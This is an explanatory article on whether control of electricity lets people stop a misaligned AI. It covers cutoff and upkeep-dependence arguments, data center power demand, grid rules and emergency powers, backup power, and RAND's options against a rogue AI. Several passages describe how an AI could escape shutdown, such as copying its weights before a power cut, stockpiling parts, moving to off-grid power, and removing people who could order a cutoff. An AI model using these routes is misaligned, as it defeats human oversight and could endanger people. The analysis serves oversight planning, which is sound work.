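# Electricity and the Power Grid as a Human Check on Misaligned AI

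## What does it mean to say that electricity gives humans an off-switch?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, which stop when their electricity stops. Companies keep the chips for the largest systems in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and their cooling and network equipment. Developers use these sites for training, the long computation that builds a model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both use a lot of power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives a range of tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW) per site. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

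Power plants generate electricity by burning gas or coal, splitting uranium, or harnessing water, wind or sunlight. The grid is the network of lines, transformers and switches that carries it from plants to customers. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so grid operators constantly decide which plants run and how much they produce, a job they call dispatch. People staff the control rooms, bring in the fuel, and repair or replace whatever breaks. A typical data center draws its power through a grid connection, a physical link that needs a permit, and keeps batteries and generators for backup power.

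A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a common reason to worry about a misaligned AI that is much more intelligent than people: if its goals are bad, power over humans would plausibly help it achieve them. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse.

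Many policy documents use the broader phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases in which people passively give up control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

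Electricity comes into the discussion because the equipment that powers and runs AI is hard to move. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it to another country, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and a source of power. Alan Turing mentioned cutting the machines' power as early as 1951, and people still bring it up. Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* came out of a conversation in which unplugging AI was one of the key questions.

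How useful an electrical off-switch is depends on when people need it. Early on, a developer that distrusts a model can stop the program or revoke its access without cutting the power. Electricity matters later, when software controls have failed but people still control the switches, power plants and fuel. Later still, cutting the power may not help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that the simple shutdown argument assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in hardware they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. They accept that these conditions can hold, particularly for a model on known machines. But cutting power to the AI would not remove any copy it has sent elsewhere, or undo what other people and systems have already done based on its output.

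### Two separate claims

The claim that AI "needs our electricity" may mean either of two things. One is that people could stop a misaligned AI by cutting its power (deliberate cutoff). The other is that the AI needs human workers to keep its power running, even if no one tries to cut it (upkeep dependence).

The case for a deliberate cutoff rests on four premises:

1. The AI can run only on large, power-hungry sites that people are able to find. More efficient AI threatens this premise, since a model that needs little power could carry on in many small places after the big sites went dark.
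2. People recognize the danger while they can still act. An AI that hides its aims, or moves quickly, threatens this one.
3. People can reach and shut off every source of power that feeds those sites. Most of the engineering objections belong here: gas plants on the data center's own land, a nuclear reactor next door, private solar panels and batteries, data centers in orbit, and AI software inside the systems that run the grid.
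4. The people who are able to cut the power decide to do it, and keep it off for long enough. The objections here are political, because a shutdown has costs and someone has to accept them.

The argument from upkeep dependence requires only three premises. If they hold, the AI has a reason to keep certain people alive and working.

1. The AI's power supply would fail without continuing human work. Solar panels and reactors that run for long periods with little attention cast doubt on how soon that would happen.
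2. The AI could not take over the work with machines before the supply failed. Robots and automated power plants are the main objection, and more efficient AI adds to it by shrinking the supply that needs looking after.
3. The AI has goals that reach past the moment of failure, and it sees the failure coming. An AI with short-term goals, or a badly mistaken one, escapes the argument here.

Each claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose robots ran and repaired every plant and line that feeds a data center. The AI would need no human workers, but soldiers could still cut its power by destroying a transformer. Now suppose that people do all the repairs, but the AI runs in a fortified compound with its own gas turbines, under a government that supports it. Nobody who wants to stop the AI can get near the switches, but the power would still fail if all the turbine mechanics and pipeline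 crews died.

The two situations also give the AI different motives. An AI that depends on workers has a reason to protect them, while one that only faces the threat of a cutoff has a reason to get rid of whoever could order it.

A bargaining model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, keeps the two kinds of leverage apart. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce with no human contribution, so that 1 − θ measures its dependence on people. Let γ be the loss people could inflict on the AI if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of the same full output. Let *x*ₕ be the share of all resources that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

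*x*ₕ < (1 − θ) + γ.

In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, an AI that makes resources four times as productive when people use them lowers *x*ₕ to a quarter. If that AI could produce 90 percent of its full output without people, its dependence would be 0.1. That is not enough to protect people's standard of living unless they could also inflict a loss of more than 15 percent of the AI's full output.

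Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves, because machines take over human work and a given amount of damage matters less to an AI that can produce more. The assumption about damage fits a total blackout poorly, because the loss would grow with the amount the AI could produce. If people could cut all of the AI's power and keep it off, the AI would lose everything it could have produced alone. In the model, γ would then equal θ, and the right-hand side would equal 1 however capable the AI was. Greater capability would weaken this threat only indirectly, by helping the AI to find power that people cannot reach, to avoid detection, or to talk people out of acting.

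### The AI Impacts argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued for upkeep dependence in a blog post titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with such a system to everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. AI Impacts replies that the AI would not necessarily win if humans lost. It argues that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" because current AI systems run on electricity from a grid, and people operate the power plants and make replacements for the countless parts that can break.

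The idea that machines will depend on people is much older than modern AI. Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. His argument was one of only two sources Kaj Sotala had when asking forum readers for more examples in *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, for a survey of responses to AI risk.

AI Impacts considers four objections. One is that the AI could work out how to run everything by itself. It might be able to, but it could not be confident without practice, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as human ones would lower this risk to the AI a lot but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still could not repair a power plant.

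An AI might first practice maintaining its own electric grid. AI Impacts replies that people would detect this much more easily than they would detect an AI lying about its goals, since a lie may leave no visible trace. But people who see an AI-run grid may be pleased with it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that companies will race to automate every stage of AI production as soon as AI systems can handle it. If so, an AI could practice on jobs that humans had asked it to do.

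The next objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the workers until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts agrees that this is possible, but thinks it would be significantly harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need all the relevant people and they live all over the world. It may be less difficult for electricity, because a utility sells power to customers who pay, and its engineers keep the plant running without having to approve of each customer's plans. Mohseni finds that when an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group no better off than if it had made no deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Power workers would have leverage only if they acted together, or if the AI had no other supplier.

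A critical commenter on the post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need an Earth fit for humans for more than zero days, and finds it an interesting question how many more. The commenter argues that the post does little to answer this because it doesn't consider the problems from the viewpoint of an AI that wants to solve them, and that it therefore overstates the difficulties and misses obvious partial remedies.

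Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar complaint in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that people start from an outcome they like, such as AIs keeping humans around, and then invent reasons an AI might want it. They write that humans would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant.

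The commenter has a point. Before doing anything hostile, an AI planning for its electricity needs might stockpile spare parts, switch off most of its chips to make fuel last, or move to solar panels, and AI Impacts discusses none of these options. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is a weaker objection because it concerns an AI that can already build the plant, while upkeep dependence is a claim about the period before that. The dispute is largely over how long that period lasts.

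### Whom dependence protects

AI Impacts also considers a final objection, that the AI might not care whether it dooms itself. It replies that the scenario it is criticizing assumes an AI with long-term goals, which the AI must survive to pursue. The deterrent wouldn't work on an AI without such goals. If its goal will be complete by tonight, it loses nothing when the grid fails next week. AI Impacts concedes this, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. That is a fair reply about planned conquest, but a less reassuring one about malice or error. Some humans commit murder-suicide, as AI Impacts notes, and an AI could underestimate how much it relied on people until it ran out of spare parts.

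Even for a far-sighted AI, this reason to spare people would cover only those it needed, who might be a small part of humanity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough to fill the gaps in a highly automated economy. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thought it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles. Even tens of millions would be about one percent of the world's population or less. The protection would also be temporary. Mohseni compares humans to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

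An AI that depends on humans for upkeep could still gain power. Cotra calls AI systems and machines "self-sufficient AI" if they could maintain and multiply themselves with no humans alive. Cotra argues that AIs would have to reach that point before they killed everyone, but that they could plausibly take over the world and hold it firmly while people still did key physical jobs. A takeover also might not involve mass killing. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that it would kill billions of people closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

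In such a world, as Lee described it, an AI might make all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do at a reasonable cost, and hoped that people would not put up with it. A strike by power plant workers would be a deliberate cutoff, but they would need enough freedom to organize it, and an AI that depended on them would have a strong reason to take that freedom away.

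## How much power does AI need, and how hard is it to get?

A deliberate cutoff works only if AI depends on large sites that people can find. The main reason to think it does is the amount of electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. That is about what 55 one-gigawatt reactors running continuously would produce in a year, but only 1.5 percent of world electricity demand. The IEA expects data centers to use around 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent of demand.

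AI accounts for less than half of the electricity that data centers use. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more in 2025, while use by all data centers rose by about 70 TWh. If the AI-focused sites accounted for that entire rise, they used about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44 percent of the total. Their share was smaller if other data centers grew too. The estimate leaves out AI run in ordinary data centers.

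Data centers use roughly 4.5 percent of all electricity in the United States, according to Marshall (2026) in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* puts expected national generation for 2026 at 4,400 TWh, so data centers would use about 200 TWh, or 23 GW on average. Smith, Hubbard and Newkirk (2026) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that the share could reach 11.8 percent by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

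Estimates of how much electricity US data centers use today differ, and forecasts differ more. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) puts current use at only around 100 TWh. For 2035, US utilities together expected about 1,350 TWh, while S&P Global's own analysts expected 700. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM, the largest US grid operator, had planned to buy 6,800 MW of extra generating capacity but may need as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers.

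Construction is still fast. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the US to add 21 GW of data center demand in 2026. That is close to the average draw of all existing US data centers, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

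### The largest sites

As of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 is second with about 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The biggest project on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

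These figures are for IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. The whole site needs more, mostly for cooling. Epoch AI estimates the site's total by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak power-usage effectiveness. Its default is about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For New Carlisle, this gives 1,037 × 1.2, or about 1,244 MW. Colossus 2 would need more, about 1,324 MW at the default of 1.4, even though its computers need less. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI says its IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for New Carlisle is a range of 740 to 1,450 MW of IT power.

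The size of these data centers doesn't show how much power a misaligned AI would need, because companies build at this scale to train new models and serve many customers at once. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many jobs in parallel or divide its machines among several users, so one dangerous system might occupy only a small part of a site. Cutting all power to New Carlisle would stop whatever was running there, but the site's size is weak evidence that an AI could not keep running somewhere much smaller.

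### How a data center gets a grid connection

Procedures differ between regions, but a large US customer usually goes through four steps.

1. **Request.** The developer tells the utility or transmission owner where it wants power, how much, and by when. It may have to put down a deposit, partly because some developers file requests for projects they may never build.
2. **Study.** Engineers model the grid with the new customer added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, and for times when there would not be enough generation.
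3. **Upgrades.** The utility or transmission owner orders and installs whatever the study found missing. This may be a transformer, a set of high-voltage circuit breakers or a new line. The developer often has to promise money in advance, so that other customers don't pay for equipment that nobody ends up using.
4. **Energization.** The utility switches on the connection, often in stages as the site fills up.

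The law firm Foley & Lardner writes in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that, under PJM's 2025 rules, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade. Federal regulators have since told PJM to offer a temporary service that starts earlier but that PJM may interrupt. Customers who take it agree to curtailment in advance, although the purpose is to protect the grid rather than to check AI.

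The upgrades can take years. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and breakers sooner. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, with timelines of up to six years. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer can therefore finish a building before power is available for it.

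Generation is short as well. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on when demand peaks, and new factories and homes will need some of that too. They expect the country's spare capacity to run out by 2027. Much more than 15 GW is under construction, but most of it is solar, wind and batteries, and grid operators count only part of that capacity because it may not be available at the peak. New power plants also need grid connections, which Morgan Lewis says take around 53 months to process on average. Customers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025, compared with at most 11 GW a year for some time before 2024, so new buyers have to wait for turbines too. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building power plants on their own land.

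China's electricity demand grew by 5.1 percent in 2025 to more than 9,500 TWh, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That increase of roughly 460 TWh was nearly as much as all the world's data centers used that year. Much of it went to buildings and transport, so it doesn't prove that Chinese data centers get connected quickly. But electricity is less likely to be the main limit on AI in a country that can add that much supply in a year. If power shortages delayed American projects long enough, some construction could move to places with more electricity.

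### What US regulators decided in 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. The states regulate sales to final customers and have traditionally treated data centers as their responsibility. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large users to the transmission system.

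FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each had 60 days to justify its existing rules for large customers or propose better ones. The orders covered five areas: faster studies, fair sharing of costs, data centers next to power plants, new services for customers who can reduce their use, and joint studies of data centers and the plants that would supply them. They apply to new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, and FERC suggested finishing the studies in 60 to 90 days (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

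FERC's stated aim was to speed up connections and help the US lead in AI. None of the five areas covers what AI systems a data center will run or whether its owner can control them. If the connection queue slows the development of dangerous AI, federal policy is working to weaken that check.

PJM tried to go further by proposing that, starting in June 2027, new data centers of 50 MW or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought new generation with them. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The decision left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The ruling concerned who may order a curtailment and did not give data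 centers a general right to uninterrupted power. In May, the Department of Energy had let PJM curtail large users during a heat wave, as Zhang (2026) describes in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*.

The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). States can also slow grid connections. In August, the governor of Texas ordered audits of the public subsidies, water use and local community effects of data center projects before they connect to the state's main grid.

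### Can a gigawatt site stay hidden?

A large AI data center probably couldn't stay hidden for long, at least in a country with public records. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements and the news, then studies satellite images, permits and, in some cases, drone or thermal images. If it doesn't know which chips a site has, it can estimate the IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites in August, with satellite images and a construction timeline for each. The IEA's own satellite tracking showed that the capacity of specialized AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months.

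Grid operators can find customers of this size without satellites. PJM's plan included a registry of large users (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The registry and the 50 MW definition of a large customer were among the few parts that FERC accepted, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). In an emergency, officials in PJM's 13 states could start with the registry.

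Smaller sites are much harder to track. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2026. It thinks it has missed few of the largest sites, so most of the remaining capacity is probably at smaller sites or ones it doesn't try to cover. A company could divide New Carlisle's 1,244 MW among 26 sites of 48 MW each, and none would meet PJM's definition of a large customer. The local utilities would still know each site as a customer, but someone would have to work out which sites belonged to the same company.

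A satellite image also cannot show which model is running in a building. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user, but an image of the site would not show this. To stop one particular AI, people would need records from the companies involved or would have to cut power to many sites at once.

### Sites that already have power

A misaligned AI, or a developer it had deceived, would need years to build new sites if it wanted several times its current computing power, and utilities, equipment makers and local officials could each refuse. That is an obstacle to an AI that needs to grow before it can do serious harm. But these people decide based on cost, reliability and local impact, so a well-funded project with good paperwork would pass regardless of what its software would do. Proposals to make grid access depend on AI safety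 would change that, but the 2026 federal orders contain no such condition.

The AI might also not need to build new data centers. It could rent space in existing ones or make heavier use of the machines it already runs on. A company that replaces one model with another at New Carlisle doesn't have to ask the utility for a new connection if the site stays within the power it already has.

Most of the new rules also don't affect sites that are already connected to the grid. FERC said its June orders were not meant to disrupt agreements that large customers had already negotiated, and PJM's rejected plan covered only new data centers. In a January 2026 emergency order, the Department of Energy authorized PJM to have data centers run their backup generators as a last resort during a power shortage (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). That would reduce the load on the grid, but the chips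 could keep running on the site's own electricity.

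## How would people cut power to a data center?

To cut the power, someone opens a circuit breaker, a switch that can safely interrupt a large current. There are breakers at points along the path from the power plant to the chips, and different people control them. At a site that buys electricity from the grid, a transmission line brings in power at high voltage, often 138,000 volts or more, and transformers in a substation lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of breakers and controls, divides the power among the buildings. Inside, the current usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the supply fails, and then reaches the racks that hold the servers.

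| Where | Who can open the circuit | How, and how fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or utility substation | The utility or transmission operator | Remotely from a control room or by hand at the substation; the breaker takes about a tenth of a second | Everything that has backup power |
| The site's own substation and main switchgear | The data center's staff, and sometimes the utility | Remotely from the site's control room or by hand; seconds to minutes | Everything that has backup power |
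| UPS and batteries | The data center's staff | Usually by hand, in some halls with an emergency power-off button; minutes | Other halls |
| Racks and servers | The data center's staff or the AI developer | By software from anywhere, or by hand one rack at a time | Other racks |

A breaker opens quickly, and most of the delay comes from people deciding to cut power, passing on the order and carrying it out. Some cuts skip those steps. *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, describes customers whose power use falls on an electronic instruction, or automatically when a relay detects that the grid's frequency is too low. Customers in ERCOT's emergency program have either 10 or 30 minutes to respond.

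Cutting power by hand is slower but doesn't depend on control software, which an AI might have tampered with. It is practical at a substation but much less so at the racks, because there are so many of them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports about 140 kilowatts (kW) per rack in the company's newest AI data centers, so 100 megawatts (MW) of servers would fill around 700 racks.

### Batteries, then generators

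If a site has backup power, its servers keep running after someone opens the utility's breaker. The newsletter post *Dark Gigawatts*, by occamedge, lists the order in which a site's equipment responds to changes in power. Capacitors in the newest servers react within milliseconds, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in under a second, and large batteries for the whole site within seconds, followed by reserve generators. In an outage, the UPS typically needs to last only a few minutes, because diesel generators can usually start and take over in less than a minute.

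After that, the limit is fuel. A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) it produces. A site that draws 100 MW uses 100,000 kWh in an hour, so its generators burn

100,000 kWh × 0.07 gallons per kWh = 7,000 gallons an hour.

Operators commonly store enough fuel for one or two days, which for this site would be 168,000 to 336,000 gallons. After that, the site would need a full road tanker roughly every 75 minutes. Outages that long are unusual, but Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a small site in Virginia ran on diesel generators for 24 hours after its gas turbines failed.

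Cutting power at the substation could take a day or more to stop a site with full diesel backup, unless people also shut down the generators. They could at least turn back the fuel trucks, but the generators would still give an AI, or a company that refused to cooperate, many hours to take other steps.

Backup generators are plentiful in the United States. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation was unused nationwide, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That is more than the average draw of all US data centers, although some of this capacity belongs to factories and other large customers.

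But AI training halls do not always have full backup. Microsoft left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, at its Atlanta AI site because it judged the grid there reliable enough. Microsoft gives an availability of 99.99 percent, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The site has some energy storage, but it is meant to smooth out swings in power use. If the utility opened its breaker there, the GPUs would probably stop almost at once. Training can tolerate this because developers save progress at intervals and can resume from the last save.

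Inference is different because customers notice when it stops. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or more than $11 million an hour. With that much revenue at stake, a company has a strong reason to pay for backup. Backing up the whole New Carlisle site with diesel would burn about 87,000 gallons an hour, or nearly ten tankers, so the largest sites may look for an alternative.

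### Who has the authority?

The data center's operator has the most freedom to cut power, since it can shut down its own equipment for any reason its contracts allow. A developer that rents space can stop its own software and ask the operator to shut down the equipment.

A utility controls a breaker but generally may not open it whenever it likes. It has to serve customers who pay their bills and follow its technical rules. It can usually disconnect a customer for nonpayment, for safety, or when the grid operator orders it to.

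Grid operators can order power cuts to keep the grid stable. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07*, issued to Duke Energy during the January 2026 storm, describes the chain of command. A balancing authority balances supply and demand in its area. A reliability coordinator above it has the highest authority over the grid's operation and can declare an energy emergency. If other measures fail, transmission operators disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system, a step called load shedding. ERCOT is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for its region, according to its *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

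State regulators set many of the terms on which large customers get power, and Texas has especially detailed rules. The federal government has two emergency powers that might apply to an AI.

The first is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the US electricity system operates. The emergency is supposed to come from something like a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, although the Duke order also cites "other causes". Section 202(c) allows orders that require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. An order to stop delivering it to one customer when electricity was plentiful would stretch that wording. The department's January 2026 orders used section 202(c) only to switch data centers to backup power.

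The second power covers a "grid security emergency". Under the federal regulations on eCFR, the president must declare one in writing before the energy secretary can give orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. Utility Dive reports that these orders expire within 15 days unless the president authorizes new ones. The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers cyberattacks and physical attacks that seriously affect the grid's reliability. That might well include an AI hacking the grid, but probably not an AI secretly copying itself or helping someone make a biological weapon.

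Courts may not accept a creative reading of either law. Lawfare notes, in a discussion of another emergency statute, the Defense Production Act, that judges are skeptical when agencies use ambiguous wording to claim vast authority. But a utility might obey a federal order before a judge saw it, and an hour could be enough to cut the power. Lawmakers wrote none of these powers with a dangerous AI in mind, so the fastest legal route is still for the operator to agree to shut down.

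### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas passed a law in June 2025 that Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes as a "kill switch" for data centers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is narrower than that name suggests. Its purpose is to keep the grid working during shortages, and it has separate rules for different customers:

- **New customers on the transmission system.** The utility must have a way to cut the customer's power use during load shedding, and must install any equipment this needs before it connects the customer. The rule covers only customers that connect after December 31, 2025, and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities.
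- **Large customers with backup generators.** These are new or expanded sites of at least 75 MW whose backup can supply half or more of their demand. When ERCOT has used up nearly all its other options, it can direct the utility to make them either run their generators or reduce their use.
- **Large customers next to an existing power plant.** If the plant was already operating on the grid by September 2025, state regulators can attach conditions to the arrangement, including cuts in an emergency.

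The law also created a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand on at least 24 hours' notice. Under a separate rule, regulators can order a data center to disconnect if it drops off the grid during brief disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

The rules for data centers next to existing power plants come closest to an off-switch. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) describes three messages. The first warns the data center and the power plant to be ready. Within 30 minutes of the second, the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup, and the plant must send its full output to the grid. The third lets them return to normal.

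By May 2026, regulators had approved two such arrangements. One pairs a 265 MW data center with a wind farm of about the same capacity in Armstrong County, and the other a 760 MW data center with a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Both data centers can comply with ERCOT's instruction without turning off any computers if they have enough backup power.

In July the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a second data center at the wind farm, a 260 MW AI site that the developer Crusoe planned with Google. The companies argued that it should not have to shut down along with the first, since the two together would use almost twice what the wind farm could produce. The commission disagreed because, if only the first shut down, the second would use the wind farm's electricity and little or none would reach the grid (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data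 centers*, 2026).

The new site must therefore disconnect completely from ERCOT's grid within 30 minutes of an instruction. Utility Dive reports that this includes opening a physical breaker if necessary, and that the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. ERCOT is supposed to give an hour's warning when it can. Crusoe objected that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage servers and could lose data, but the commission replied that the grid's needs came first and that developers had accepted the risk in return for a faster connection.

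That ruling would be useful to anyone planning a deliberate cutoff, because it treats complete disconnection as a normal condition of service and makes protecting the customer's hardware a secondary concern. ERCOT's messages also give staff at the grid operator, the utility and the data center a procedure to follow.

But the rules may encourage companies to make their sites harder to shut down. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that data centers of this kind would now essentially need enough backup to run off the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an "untested assumption". White & Case suggests that the shutdown rule could encourage long-duration batteries and sites with no grid connection. The wider Armstrong County site already has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. Sites like that generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process,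 according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

### Copies at other sites

Cutting power to a data center stops only the copies of a model that run there. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. Training is spreading across sites too. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that training the largest models now takes more than two data centers, and Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers. Cutting power at one site might stall a training run that used all of the linked sites, but it wouldn't affect a finished model serving customers from a data center in another state.

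A model could also move while people were preparing to cut the power. Suppose it has a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it elsewhere in a little over 13 minutes. Under the Texas rules, the data center has 30 minutes to respond, possibly after an hour's warning.

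The copy would need suitable computers at its destination, but not a gigawatt site. One of Microsoft's new racks has more than 14 terabytes of memory that its GPUs can share, which is more than enough for this model. People trying to contain an AI would therefore do better to cut the network connections before the power, or at the same time. They would also have to secure the site afterward, because a power cut doesn't erase stored files and the model could start again once someone restored the supply.

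To stop every copy, many operators and utilities, probably in several countries, would have to cut the power before the AI could react.

Cutting power to many large sites at once could also harm the grid. When a data center suddenly stops drawing power, the brief excess of electricity pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages* describes how a local rise to 60.3 hertz could trip one substation and then spread to others. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* lists 24 smaller events on the Texas grid since November 2023. In each, large customers abruptly cut their use by a total of 102 to 432 MW. Frequency typically rose only to between 60.02 and 60.04 hertz and recovered within two minutes. Losing several gigawatt sites in the same second would disturb the grid much more, so grid operators would want to reduce power plant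 output as the sites are cut off.

### RAND's paper on a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

If an AI had already copied itself around the world, people might never catch up by cutting power to one site after another. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the research organization RAND, studied this situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He looked for measures that could have global reach and that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

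Vermeer examines three other options, leaving out cutting power to data centers because it is too local and attacking power infrastructure because that would be hard to do on a global scale. Vermeer also supposes that the AI might be able to survive without human maintainers, in which case its need for upkeep would give people no protection.

The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The chips might survive even then, because a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may have similar protection.

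The pulse might do more damage to power lines and transformers, so it could stop the AI by cutting off its electricity, but it would cut off everyone else's too. People would lose much of the power, communications and computing they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

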